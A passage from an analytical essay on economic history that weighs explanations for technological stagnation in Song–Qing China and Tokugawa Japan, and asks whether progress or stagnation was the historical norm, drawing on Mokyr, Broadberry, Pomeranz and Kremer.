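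Lin puts the population in 1109 at 121 million, so even this output comes to about 1.2 kilograms of iron per person a year, enough for a small hoe. The output estimate is also shaky because it relies on 1960s work by the historian Robert Hartwell, who had to infer production partly from tax receipts. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, later argued that the records can't support a reliable total, though he too thinks the industry was large.

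Gunpowder is somewhat older than the Song, but the first printed recipes for it are in a Song military manual of 1044. In the same decade, a craftsman named Bi Sheng made movable type out of baked clay. Movable type didn't replace woodblock printing, in which the printer carves each page into a single block, because a script with thousands of characters needs an enormous stock of type. The scholar Shen Kuo described a magnetic needle in 1088, and sailors were using the compass by the early twelfth century.

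In the thirteenth century, someone adapted a water-powered silk-reeling machine to spin hemp. Lin calls it as advanced as anything Europe had until about 1700. It may have fallen out of use mainly because cotton replaced hemp as everyday cloth under the Ming. A machine that mainly twists fibres together can make usable thread from hemp, because the fibres are long. Cotton fibres are short, so a machine also has to draw them out evenly, which British inventors managed only in the eighteenth century.

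The improvements in farming affected the most people. Early in the eleventh century, a Song emperor bought quick-ripening Champa rice, originally from what is now Vietnam, and had it distributed to farmers in the Yangzi delta. It resisted drought and allowed two or even three harvests a year. The economic historian Kang Chao, cited by Lin, counted 68 major farm tools that appeared in China between 221 BC and modern times. Of these, 35 date from 961 to 1279 and only four from 1369 to 1644, a fall from about eleven new tools a century to between one and two. The count depends on which farming manuals survive, but lost books alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop. Human Progress is right that invention slowed, at least for farm tools.

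### When did Chinese incomes fall behind?

The best current estimates don't fit the rest of the story well. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, find that Chinese productivity rose between the 980s and the 1120s, as the list of inventions would suggest. Yet income per person in Song China's Malthusian economy fell over the same years, because Champa rice and new land fed a population that grew faster than output.

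Productivity did not grow significantly between the 1120s and the 1620s. The estimates have gaps around changes of dynasty, so nobody can say exactly when growth stopped. It may have stopped well before the Ming took power, since the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, captured the Song capital and the iron-producing north in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest over the following century and a half. The population was about 121 million in 1109 and 60 million in 1391, according to Lin's table.

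Broadberry and Zhai compare the richest parts of China with the richest parts of Europe. In the eleventh century, the district around the Song capital, Kaifeng, had more than twice Britain's income per person, though comparing a capital district with a whole country slightly overstates China's lead. Around 1400, incomes in the Yangzi delta were level with those in Italy, then the richest part of Europe. The Netherlands pulled ahead in the sixteenth century, but the delta nearly caught up in the mid-seventeenth, when the wars that ended the Ming killed about a quarter of China's population and left the survivors with more land each. Britain overtook the delta only at the very end of that century. Delta incomes then fell for more than a hundred years, and by the 1820s they were about half the Dutch level.

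For China as a whole, the gap appears earlier. *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2017) puts China behind Italy by 1300, before the Ming dynasty began. In the version of the paper quoted in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing* (Batson, 2017), Britain had caught up with China by 1400. The economic historian Debin Ma, interviewed by On Humans in *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, sees a flat line in imperial China rather than a long decline. He thinks a gap with Europe may have opened by 1700, but that all such gaps were small before the Industrial Revolution.

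The productivity figures are rougher than the income figures. Few records of Chinese tools and buildings survive, so Broadberry and Zhai assume that capital grew in step with output, and they use the number of book titles as a measure of education. Their dates for the divergence don't depend on those assumptions.

If the sea ban had caused the divergence, the gap should have opened while the ban was strict, or soon after. The richest part of China fell behind for good around 1700, more than 130 years after the court relaxed the ban. The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, cleared people from much of the coast for a time, but legalised private overseas trade in 1684, just before the long decline in incomes began.

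### Why did no industrial revolution follow?

Joseph Needham, the British scholar who documented much of early Chinese science, asked why China lost such a large lead. The answers differ mainly in how much of the loss they attribute to rulers.

Joel Mokyr gives rulers the largest role. In *The Lever of Riches*, he argued that the Chinese state had done much of the innovating, for example by spreading new crops, publishing farming manuals and running ironworks. After about 1400 it lost interest, and no private group took its place. The distribution of Champa rice fits this account well, as does the water-driven astronomical clock that the official Su Song built for the emperor around 1090. The Jurchen carried the clock off in 1127, and the technique died out because the court had been its only customer, much as palace writing had died out in Greece. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*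 (1992), Mokyr adds that central bureaucracies tend towards routine, and describes Qing China as a regime that suffocated innovation.

If Mokyr is right, Chinese rulers did a good deal of harm, but mostly by ceasing to support technology. The Human Progress essay describes a different failing, and forbidding rulers to ban technology would not have fixed this one. Mokyr's explanation leaves open why private inventors didn't make up for the lost support, even though China had rich merchants, large markets and a booming book trade in the late Ming.

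Mark Elvin answered that question with his "high-level equilibrium trap", which he set out in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973). His argument, with additions by later writers, has the following steps:

1. China had family farms, private land and good markets early, so farmers adopted the best available methods and pushed yields close to the limit of what anyone could do without modern science.
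2. The population kept growing, while new farmland ran short.
3. Workers became cheap and materials expensive, so a machine that saved labour but used wood and metal no longer paid for itself.
4. Each family had less left over after feeding itself, which reduced both savings and the market for manufactured goods.
5. Only inputs from modern industry, such as chemical fertiliser and powered pumps, could have raised farm output much further, and no small step led there.

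The economy in this account is trapped because it works well. Nobody forbids anything, and each farmer and merchant makes a sensible choice.

Lin's main objection is that land per person didn't shrink steadily. His figures are in mu, each roughly a sixth of an acre.

| Date | Farmland per person (mu) |
|---|---|
| About 1100 | 5.5 |
| About 1391 | 8.7 |
| About 1592 | 4.0 |
| About 1657 | 7.9 |
| About 1776 | 3.3 |
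| About 1848 | 2.7 |

If crowding had stopped people from inventing labour-saving tools, they should have started again around 1391, when each person had over 50 percent more land than in the Song, but they didn't. Lin adds that farmers in southern China were busy nearly all year even in the 1920s, so they would have welcomed tools that saved time at harvest. He also cites an estimate that 31 percent of China's net domestic product in 1933 was available for uses other than essential consumption, far more than early industrialisation needed.

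The first objection is strong against using the trap to explain the fourteenth century, even allowing for poor population counts. But Elvin applied the trap mainly to the later empire, which it explains better. Land was scarce by 1776, and Broadberry and Zhai also attribute much of the fall in Qing incomes to population outgrowing farmland. The figure for 1933 is weaker evidence, because China had railways and imported machinery by then.

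Lin's own explanation starts from how people invent. Each time a farmer or craftsman tries something slightly different, the result is like a random draw. If it beats the best method so far, he has an invention. Suppose that people have made n independent trials of this kind. The chance that the next one beats them all is then

1 / (n + 1)

so it is 1 in 100 after 99 trials and 1 in 10,000 after 9,999. More people make more trials, which helped China, because it had about twice Europe's population until around 1300. But the improvements get rarer as the best method gets better, and the rate of invention falls with no decree and no loss of talent.

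Invention can restart when people have new material to work with or when they turn to science. When the Chinese moved south, they switched from millet and wheat to rice, which yielded about three times as much on the same land. There were then many easy improvements to find, and Lin thinks this helps explain the Song burst. Science helps people decide what to try, and an experimenter can make more trials in a year than thousands of farmers make in their lives. Europe changed to this way of inventing after the seventeenth century, but China did not.

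Lin blames the examinations for that, but his argument differs from the one in the Human Progress essay. Government office was the best career in China, and to compete for it a boy had to memorise 431,286 characters of Confucian classics. This took about six years at 200 characters a day, and he then had commentaries to read. Clever people therefore had little reason to learn mathematics or do experiments. Lin does not think the system crushed new ideas. The philosopher Wang Yangming taught that all people were equal and could find truth by intuition, and his followers founded hundreds of academies even though the Ming court banned his teaching three times.

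It is hard to blame the examinations, because the Song also relied on them in the period that produced the 35 new farm tools and coke-smelted iron. The Mongols had already revived the examinations in 1315, before the Ming took power, though the Ming later made the required essay form much more rigid. Lin uses the examinations to explain why China had no scientific revolution in the seventeenth century, and they could still help explain that. But historians disagree about how much science contributed to the first British factories, as Lin acknowledges.

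Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), doubted that China had failed. He argued that the Yangzi delta was as developed as England until about 1800 and that both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its towns and could draw on land in the Americas. By around 1815, on the estimates he used, English coal gave as much heat as at least 15 million acres of woodland. Replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. China's best coal was in the north-west, far from the delta. Even the Song iron industry fits this pattern, since it developed in the north, near coal and a huge capital city, while most Chinese people later lived in the south.

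The newer income figures put the divergence about a century earlier than Pomeranz did, and he has since accepted a date in the eighteenth century. The earlier date counts against his argument about American cotton, because British productivity was already growing from the 1640s, long before that cotton mattered. It is less of a problem for his argument about coal, because London was burning coal on a large scale well before 1700.

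None of these accounts is complete, but the evidence suggests that Ming decrees played a fairly small role in China's stagnation. They restricted private shipping for two centuries and probably caused China to lose some skill in building large ships. Neglect by the state may have slowed invention more widely. Decrees don't explain why Song productivity growth ended, since invasion and population loss came first, or why incomes in the delta fell after 1700. Human Progress is right that China had a long period with little productivity growth, but mostly wrong about who caused it.

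### Did Japan give up the gun?

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, look like a purer case because they supposedly gave up guns, which Japanese smiths already made extremely well. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, popularized the story. Perrin wrote it with nuclear weapons in mind and admired the Japanese for turning back.

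Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades warlords were arming thousands of foot soldiers. Perrin claimed that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any country in Europe. This is a guess, since nobody counted the guns in Japan or Europe, but Japan certainly had many.

Japan's rulers then restricted guns. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified most of the country, ordered farmers to hand over their weapons, including guns. In 1607 the first Tokugawa shogun put the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, one of the main gunmaking centres, under official control and required them to get permission for each sale. Orders dwindled, and by 1706, on Perrin's figures, Kunitomo was making 35 large matchlocks in even-numbered years and 250 small ones in odd-numbered years, an average of about 140 a year.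 Perrin thought that the samurai, the warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could do without guns because the islands were hard to invade.

Specialists in Japanese history found much of this exaggerated. Lords kept guns in their castles, and samurai studied gunnery in special schools. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Sakai, like Kunitomo, was a gunmaking centre, and its gunsmiths went on supplying lords in many parts of the country.

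Farmers had guns as well. In a 2009 article, *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, the historian David Howell described how villagers used them to hunt and to scare wild boar and deer away from crops. Officials licensed these guns, and surveys from the late 1680s recorded thousands of them in the villages of some large domains. Farmers rarely brought them when they rose against their lords, which suggests that both sides had come to see guns as farm tools.

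Japan's gun production did fall, but a long peace can explain that without a ban. After 1638 Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, while European gunsmiths had customers who were nearly always at war. A well-kept matchlock lasts for decades, so an army at peace buys few new ones.

Japanese gun design did stagnate. European armies changed from matchlocks to flintlocks around 1700, while Japanese smiths, who knew about flintlocks, mostly kept making matchlocks. In the 1630s the shoguns had forbidden Japanese people to go abroad and limited foreign trade to a few channels, which cut gunsmiths off from most foreign competition. A 1635 order also banned ships able to carry more than 500 koku of rice, or about 75 tons, but the government exempted merchant ships in 1638.

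Japan's economy grew despite these restrictions. Broadberry and Zhai report that Japanese income per person overtook China's during the eighteenth century, when Japan was the more closed country. Japan was much smaller than China, though, and did not overtake the Yangzi delta until after 1868. The Japanese estimates cover only a few years, but they are a reason to doubt that closing its coast was enough to make a country poor.

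In July 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry steamed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate lifted its limit on ship size within months. The domain of Saga had already begun casting iron cannon from the instructions in a Dutch book. During the 1860s the shogunate and its rivals bought hundreds of thousands of foreign rifles, and in 1880 the new imperial army adopted a rifle designed in Japan. Japan was able to go from Perry's arrival to its own rifle in only 27 years partly because it had never lost its gunsmiths and partly because foreigners were eager to sell.

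The shoguns' decisions determined who could own a gun and were much of the reason new designs arrived late. They had less to do with the fall in gun production, which mostly followed from peace. But the shoguns worked hard to keep that peace, for instance by making lords leave their families in Edo as hostages, so the effects of their decisions and of peace can't be fully separated.

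## Do economic historians regard progress or stagnation as normal?

Most of the long periods of technological stagnation in medieval England, China and Japan came about without any ruler banning invention. Perhaps technology stands still unless something unusual pushes it forward, or perhaps people invent readily but wars, taxes and crowding keep wiping out the gains. In 2025 the committee for the Nobel prize in economics gave half the prize to Joel Mokyr, and its paper for general readers, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), calls stagnation "the norm for most of human history".

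The committee's main evidence is a chart of income per person in Britain and Sweden from 1300 to 1700. Incomes rose and fell but hardly grew, although people had heavy ploughs, windmills and, later, printing presses. Since the early nineteenth century, incomes in both countries have grown by about 1.5 percent a year. The chart is good evidence that incomes stagnated but weaker evidence about technology, because better techniques in a Malthusian economy mostly increase the population rather than incomes, and the ploughs and windmills were already in use before 1300.

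### Growth that fades

Most historians who call stagnation normal accept that there were periods of growth before 1800. Jack Goldstone, a historical sociologist, uses "efflorescence" for a period when population, trade, output and invention all expand for a few generations and then level off or fall back. His examples include north-western Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Dutch Golden Age and eighteenth-century China. China is the most debatable example because its population roughly tripled but, according to newer estimates, incomes in its richest region fell.

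Goldstone (2002) argues in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* that the basis of growth changed after 1800. Western economies had engines powered by fossil fuels, applied experimental science to production, and had craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. He also argues that this combination developed only in Britain and was unlikely to have developed anywhere else.

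Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, agrees that there was growth before the Industrial Revolution, but thinks most of it came from trade, peace, sound money and secure property, with technology playing a small part. A town that stops growing its own grain and makes only cloth can become richer without better looms. Economists call this Smithian growth, after Adam Smith. It can continue for decades or even centuries, but it slows once people have made most of the worthwhile trades.

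Incomes must have grown slowly before the modern era, because growth at modern rates would imply impossibly low incomes a few centuries earlier. British income per person was about $4,100 in 1890 (in 1990 dollars) and then grew by 1.4 percent a year. If it had also grown that fast for the previous 300 years, the average person in 1590 would have lived on about $60 a year, which is too little to survive on. But even slow growth adds up over centuries. Mokyr cites Angus Maddison's rough estimates that western European incomes grew by 0.13 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.15 percent from 1500 to 1820. Together those rates would triple incomes in just over eight centuries.

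Growth also attracted people who wanted to take the proceeds, which Mokyr calls one of the few reliable regularities of the pre-modern world. A city that grew rich drew tax collectors, monopolists and foreign armies. Trade had usually enriched only one city or region, so its neighbours had a strong reason to invade. Mercenaries repeatedly plundered the southern Netherlands after 1570, for example.

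Other scholars give such predators an even larger role. According to Mokyr, the economist Robert Lucas and the economic historian Eric Jones both assumed that people are inherently innovative and that technology will almost certainly progress if circumstances are right. In *Growth Recurring* (1988), Jones argued that growth tends to appear wherever rulers don't suppress it, and offered Song China and Tokugawa Japan as examples. Mokyr calls their assumption "somewhat heroic" and replies that plenty of societies made brilliant inventions before 1750 without technology becoming a major source of growth.

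The historical record can't fully settle whether people would have kept innovating without predatory rulers, because almost every society before 1800 had them. Even if Jones is right that people would have, stagnation was still what usually happened. It still counts as a default, because a tax collector who seized a weaver's profits wasn't trying to stop anybody from inventing looms. The disagreement between Jones and Mokyr matters more when asking what would have ended stagnation, since Jones's view implies that restraining rulers would have been enough and Mokyr thinks it would not.

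### Why inventions used to run out of improvements

Mokyr thinks so because he believes people before 1750 didn't know enough. He treats a technique as a recipe, a set of instructions for making or doing something. He calls knowledge of these recipes *prescriptive* and knowledge of nature, including why a recipe works, *propositional*. A technique's *epistemic base* is whatever people know about why it works, which can be as little as the fact that it does.

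People can discover a recipe by luck, but a narrow base of knowledge makes it hard to improve. A brewer who doesn't know what yeast is can try changing the temperature, the grain or the water. He will find some improvements, but he can't tell which untried changes are promising, and after a while most of the easy ones are gone. Lin describes the same slowdown in Chinese invention, with each new trial less likely than the last to beat the best method. A wider base helps by ruling out hopeless projects. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, but by the nineteenth century chemists knew enough to see that it was a waste of talent.

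Canning is a good example of a technique with a narrow base. In 1795 the Frenchman Nicolas Appert found that food kept for a long time if he put it in champagne bottles, corked them loosely, stood them in boiling water and then hammered the corks tight. English manufacturers were using tin-plated cans by the 1810s. Neither Appert nor these manufacturers knew why the method worked. Scientists argued about what made food spoil until the early 1860s, when Louis Pasteur settled the question with his work on microorganisms. Canning had helped start the argument, and Pasteur's answer gave canners a basis for choosing temperatures and cooking times.

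Steam power went through the same loop more than once. Blacksmiths and instrument makers built the first engines with little theory. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot tried to explain why a high-pressure engine used less fuel than a low-pressure one, and his work led to an early form of the second law of thermodynamics. James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. By 1850 thermodynamics was a science, and in 1859 William Rankine published a manual that engineers used to build better engines.

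In Mokyr's account, this feedback eventually became strong enough to sustain itself. The spinning machines and steam engines of 1765 to 1790 were impressive, but earlier centuries had also had bursts of invention. He can easily imagine Europe adopting cotton mills, wrought iron and stationary engines and then improving them little, as happened after the inventions of the fifteenth century. But the improvements continued after 1820, with better looms, hot-blast furnaces, railways and the telegraph. He argues that change has become the norm since then.

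The date of the switch depends on which part of the process one means. The Nobel committee traces it to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when scientists began to insist on exact measurement and repeatable experiments. Mokyr stresses the habit of sharing results openly, which spread in the seventeenth century, and the eighteenth-century societies that brought scholars and manufacturers together. Britain's Society of Arts gave out more than 6,200 prizes between 1754 and 1784. But Mokyr accepts that few important inventions of the time depended directly on great scientific discoveries, and that science proper became decisive only after 1870, and even then only for some industries.

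The theory is better than an account based only on rulers at explaining why earlier inventions lost momentum, but it is hard to test because nobody can measure an epistemic base. Mokyr himself calls claims about how little people knew, compared with what they could have known, provocative and "perhaps even irresponsible". Craftsmen with almost no theory also improved ships and clocks for centuries. The canning and steam examples are convincing about the nineteenth century, but they don't show that ignorance held back a thirteenth-century farmer, who may instead have been short of money, land or reasons to experiment.

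Goldstone and Mokyr also disagree about how lucky the switch was. Mokyr thinks that without Britain the Industrial Revolution would have come a few decades later, with more French water power and Dutch wind power, and more wool and less cotton. French engineers and German chemists had much the same knowledge as the British. But he doesn't think Europe was bound to industrialize, since wars, tax collectors or religious persecution could still have reversed its progress. Neither historian gives much support to the view that modern progress was inevitable.

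### Cardwell's law

The British historian of technology Donald Cardwell observed in 1972 that no nation had been very creative for more than a historically short period. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. Northern Italy, the Dutch Republic and Britain all led Europe in technology and then lost the lead.

Cardwell's Law is loose, because Cardwell didn't say how long a "short period" is, and Song China's creative period lasted about three centuries. A country can also lose its technological lead without stagnating. Britain fell behind Germany and the United States in several industries after 1870, but British technology was still improving faster than it had in 1770.

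Mokyr explained the pattern mainly through politics. In a 1992 article, Mokyr argued that technological change nearly always hurts somebody, and that the losers rarely fight back in the market, where a better product tends to win. They turn to laws, licences, guild rules, strikes and sometimes arson. Three things affect their chances:

- how much they stand to lose
- how concentrated the losses are compared with the gains
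- whose side the government takes

Suppose a machine would save a million households £1 a year each and cost 2,000 craftsmen £200 a year each. The households would gain £1 million a year in total, and the craftsmen would lose £400,000. But no household will spend a day campaigning over £1, while each craftsman has £200 a year at stake and probably knows many of the others. The craftsmen may well get the machine banned even though the gains are two and a half times the losses.

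This also explains why a creative society might become less creative, since successful innovators acquire something to protect. Scribes' guilds resisted the printing press in the 1460s, without much success. The printers then formed their own guilds, which had much more influence. Mokyr blames these guilds for the lack of progress in printing methods over the next three centuries. In 1772, for example, the master printers of Basel took legal action to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. *Cardwell's Law and the political economy of technological progress* (Mokyr, 1994) ties the law to this kind of politics.

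Britain also saw resistance to new machines. A law of 1551 banned gig mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth, and the authorities enforced it until the late eighteenth century. When wool workers later asked Parliament to enforce old rules against machinery or pass new ones, it refused, and in 1809 it repealed the regulations. The Nobel committee describes Parliament as a place where interest groups could reach mutually beneficial compromises. In Mokyr's own, harsher account, Parliament turned down the workers' petitions and soldiers put down the Luddites, who broke machines.

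The size and concentration of the losses don't reliably predict who wins. Handloom weavers faced ruin from the power loom and rioted in the 1820s, but failed to slow it. Farm labourers, who were scattered over the countryside, did slow the spread of threshing machines. The attitude of the authorities often seems to have mattered more. The theory doesn't explain why a government takes one side, so it is less useful for prediction.

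Mokyr doesn't regard all resistance as harmful. Most new ideas are duds, and a society that tried them all would waste enormous resources. He lists asbestos, lead additives in petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer among technologies whose costs probably exceeded their benefits. But nobody can be sure which ideas are duds until somebody tries them, and some inventions turned out far better than anyone expected. He also says it would be an exaggeration to call resistance even the most important reason Britain lost its lead.

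### Rivalry between states

Cardwell added that whenever one nation's creativity had declined, another nation had so far taken over. A continent with many independent states might therefore stay creative even if, as his law holds, no single state does so for long.

Eric Jones made this argument in *The European Miracle* (1981). Mountains, forests and seas divided Europe into several fertile regions, each able to support a state, and no ruler managed to conquer them all. An inventor, merchant or heretic who faced hostility in one state could move to another. A king who drove such people out, or taxed them too heavily, strengthened his rivals. China was usually unified, so one bad decision at court could affect nearly everybody.

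Walter Scheidel extended the argument in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Rome once ruled most of Europe's people, and no one built a comparable empire there again, whereas new dynasties repeatedly reunited China. Scheidel thinks Rome's fall was good for Europe in the very long run because it allowed competition between states and, within them, among lords, churches, cities and merchants. If he is right, the collapse that led to the loss of pottery and roof tiles also helped make later growth possible.

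Several inventions that met resistance in one place succeeded in another. Mokyr writes that, in the years around the French Revolution, French armourers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempts to make muskets from interchangeable parts. American manufacturers adopted the method, which became known as the American System. About fifty years after Blanc, the French inventor Barthélemy Thimonnier met similar opposition to his sewing machine, which also flourished in America. Regions within one state could compete in the same way. When violent crowds in the west of England kept new machines out of the woollen mills, the industry's centre moved to Yorkshire.

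The timing is a problem for this theory, because Europe was fragmented for more than a thousand years before sustained growth began. India and South-East Asia also had many competing states for long periods, without an industrial revolution. Song China doesn't fully support either side. It was a single state of about 120 million people when its inventors did their best work, but it also had dangerous neighbours to the north, which gave it good reason to want iron and gunpowder.

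Rivalry also meant war, and Britain and France were at war or on the brink of it for more than half the time between 1688 and 1815. Mokyr notes that hostile neighbours weakened the Dutch Republic, one of Europe's most inventive societies, and that the wars after the French Revolution took chemists and engineers away from industry. He lists the European system of states among the features whose effect on growth was ambiguous. Britain, where the new machines first spread widely, had no internal tariffs and no fighting on its soil, both advantages of unity.

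Political fragmentation probably helped, but only together with something else. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr suggested that Europe was politically divided but intellectually connected, so scholars could read each other's work across borders and move to escape hostile rulers. That fits Newton's Europe better than it fits the ninth century, when Europe was also divided but books were scarce. It would also explain why political rivalry alone led to so little progress for so long.

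### More people, more ideas

The best case for regarding progress as normal is Kremer's (1993) model of the whole world. *Population Growth and Technological Change* argues that technology has improved for a million years, almost imperceptibly at first, then faster and faster, because a growing population had more people who might have ideas.

The model has two parts. One is the Malthusian formula from earlier, in which α is land's share of income (Kremer uses the letter for labour's share). When income per person stays level, productivity A and population L are related by

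growth of A = α × growth of L

The other part is about invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea is also unlike a field, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them all. If g is the average person's contribution to productivity growth,

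growth of A = g × L

Putting the two together gives

growth of L = (g/α) × L

so population grows faster the larger it gets. If 10 million people increase by 0.01 percent a year, 100 million will increase by 0.1 percent. The smaller population needs 5,000 years to double, and the larger one only 500. Taken literally, the equation makes population infinite on a definite date. Three electrical engineers who fitted a similar curve in 1960 announced, presumably as a joke, that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026.

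Kremer fitted a straight line to 37 estimates of world population and its growth. The third column below shows the growth rates implied by the line, and the last column shows the growth between each date and the next in his data.

| Date | World population (millions) | Growth implied by the line (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
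| AD 200 | 190 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1300 | 360 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

Growth speeds up over the long run roughly as the model predicts, but the model's predictions for particular centuries are often badly wrong. The model also fails after about 1970, when population growth began to slow. Kremer accounts for this slowdown in a fuller version of the model, in which population can increase only so fast. Once technology improves quickly enough, incomes rise, and richer parents choose to have fewer children.

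Kremer's population figures up to 1900 come mostly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those before 200 BC rest on archaeology rather than counts. Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, so they are unlikely to have created it. McEvedy and Jones also expected population to jump after a great invention and then level off, which is not Kremer's theory. Other compilers give broadly similar totals, but the economist Brad DeLong warns on the Equitable Growth website that agreement between estimates doesn't make them correct.

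Population figures give an estimate of technical progress. World population rose from 170 million in AD 1 to 425 million in 1500, or about 0.061 percent a year. If incomes were about the same at both dates and land's share of income was a third, which Kremer considers generous, productivity grew at a third of that rate, or about 0.02 percent a year. That adds up to 36 percent over the fifteen centuries. England's productivity grew about ten times as fast between 1600 and 1800.

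### Kremer's test on separated regions

Growth might also accelerate because each invention makes the next one easier, regardless of how many people there are. Kremer answers that this effect would have to be enormous to fit the ancient data. By his calculation, a doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth didn't speed up nearly that much.

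He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when melting ice sheets raised the sea and cut off several groups of people from one another. Before the separation, the groups presumably had similar techniques and population densities, so larger regions had more people. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster and been able to feed more people per square mile by 1500.

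Population densities in 1500 followed the predicted order. Europe, Asia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about a third of a person and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania was about as sparsely populated as Australia, but its people had far simpler tools. On small Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the people had died out. Many historians now think that 50 million or more people lived in the Americas before Columbus, several times the number Kremer used, but that wouldn't change the order.

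Five regions would fall into exactly the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, so it would have had few people per square mile with almost any pre-industrial technology. Europe and Asia had horses, cattle and wheat, and the biologist Jared Diamond has argued that such plants and animals explain much of the difference. A large continent is also likely to have more useful species, so the effect of land is hard to separate from the effect of people. The Tasmanian evidence has the problems described earlier.

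### Do numbers of people matter that much?

Mokyr doubts that larger populations produce faster technological progress. A tiny minority may produce nearly all the important ideas, so a small change in that minority's share of the population could matter more than a large change in the total. China's population grew from about 100 million in 1685 to over 300 million in 1790, the century in which Europe pulled ahead. Ireland's population also grew quickly after 1750, but Ireland had no industrial revolution.

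This is less damaging than it sounds, because Kremer's model is about all the people who can eventually learn from each other. Belgium is rich, he notes, because it can use inventions from all over the world, so nobody should expect countries with more people to be more advanced. He also allows that poor people may have less chance to invent. With land's share at a third, extra people would slow invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. But a model of them all together can't explain why Britain industrialised before China, so it leaves out most of what historians want to explain.

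In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who made the argument about Europe's rival states) developed a similar model that reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a sudden rise. The model also depends on the proportion of people who work on new ideas. In a simulation that Mokyr describes, holding that proportion down delayed the Industrial Revolution by 300 years. So even in a model where growth comes from population size, it matters a great deal whether a society rewards its inventors.

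Kremer's simple equation also can't produce a decline, because as long as anybody is alive, g × L is above zero and technology improves. In Henrich's model, however, a small group loses more skill in copying than it gains from its best learners. Kremer's equation works better for a large, connected population, where somebody is likely to preserve a technique, than for a few thousand people on an island.

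### One region or the whole world?

Suppose each of ten regions had a three-in-four chance of making no lasting improvement in a given century. Stagnation would then be normal in each region. But if the regions were independent, the chance that all ten would stagnate in the same century would be less than 6 percent, and the chance that they would all stagnate for two centuries in a row would be about 0.3 percent. A historian of any one region and a historian of the world could therefore look at the same events and disagree about whether progress or stagnation was normal.

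The real regions weren't independent. *New Patterns* (Goldstone 2010) sets out historian Victor Lieberman's argument that states from France and Russia to Burma and Vietnam went through many of the same ups and downs. Plague, climate and the Mongols affected much of Eurasia at once. These shared disasters make a worldwide stop more likely than the calculation suggests.

Kremer's world population figures include three periods without growth, which might indicate that technological progress stopped worldwide. The total was 190 million in both AD 200 and 400, fell from 360 million in 1200 to 350 million in 1400, and was 545 million in both 1600 and 1650. He links the later two periods to the Mongol invasions, the Black Death, the Thirty Years War and the collapse of the Ming. These events explain why many people died, but not why technology would stop improving, and survivors of the Black Death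 had higher wages, at least in England. The figures are also so rough that rounding could easily hide a rise of a few percent.

Clark's figures imply that technology hardly improved between the years 1 and 1000, so a longer period of stagnation is possible. Kremer estimates that world population rose from 170 to 265 million over the same period, which implies that technology improved by about 12 percent if land's share of income is a quarter, as Clark assumes. Nobody knows the population of the Roman or Chinese empires well enough to choose confidently between the two estimates.

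People kept inventing things during those thousand years. While western Europeans were losing concrete and good pottery, people in China developed woodblock printing and gunpowder, Indian mathematicians worked out the decimal numerals now in general use, and Persians built windmills. Papermaking spread from China to the Islamic world. It would be hard to name a century since AD 1 in which nobody anywhere made a lasting improvement. That supports a weak version of the claim that technology advances by default, but it doesn't mean that output grew by much, and inventions elsewhere did little for families in seventh-century Britain.

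Treating the whole world as one unit is also slightly misleading for most of history. Until 1492 the Americas got nothing from Chinese printing, and even within Eurasia a technique could take centuries to spread. By Mokyr's definition, a society knows something if any of its members knows it, but the knowledge is useful only to people who can get it easily enough.

Even worldwide, technology changed so slowly before farming that the record gives little support to the idea that progress is automatic. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology progressed extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities all date from the last 10,000. Earlier human species were slower still. Hand axes, which are pear-shaped stone tools, appeared in Africa about 1.7 million years ago, and their basic design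 stayed much the same for over a million years. These earlier humans may have changed how they worked wood or skins, which rarely survive, and their brains were different from ours, so hand axes alone can't show what modern humans would do by default.

The same kind of calculation as before gives a growth rate for Kremer's earliest figures, which can be compared with the later rates. The last row shows income per person, not productivity, so it is only roughly comparable.

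| Period | Growth (% a year) | Gain in 70 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1,000,000 to 300,000 BC | 0.0001 | 0.007% | 700,000 |
| World, AD 1 to 1500 | 0.02 | 1.4% | 3,400 |
| England, 1600 to 1800 | 0.2 | 15% | 350 |
| Britain and Sweden since the early 1800s | 1.5 | 180% | 47 |

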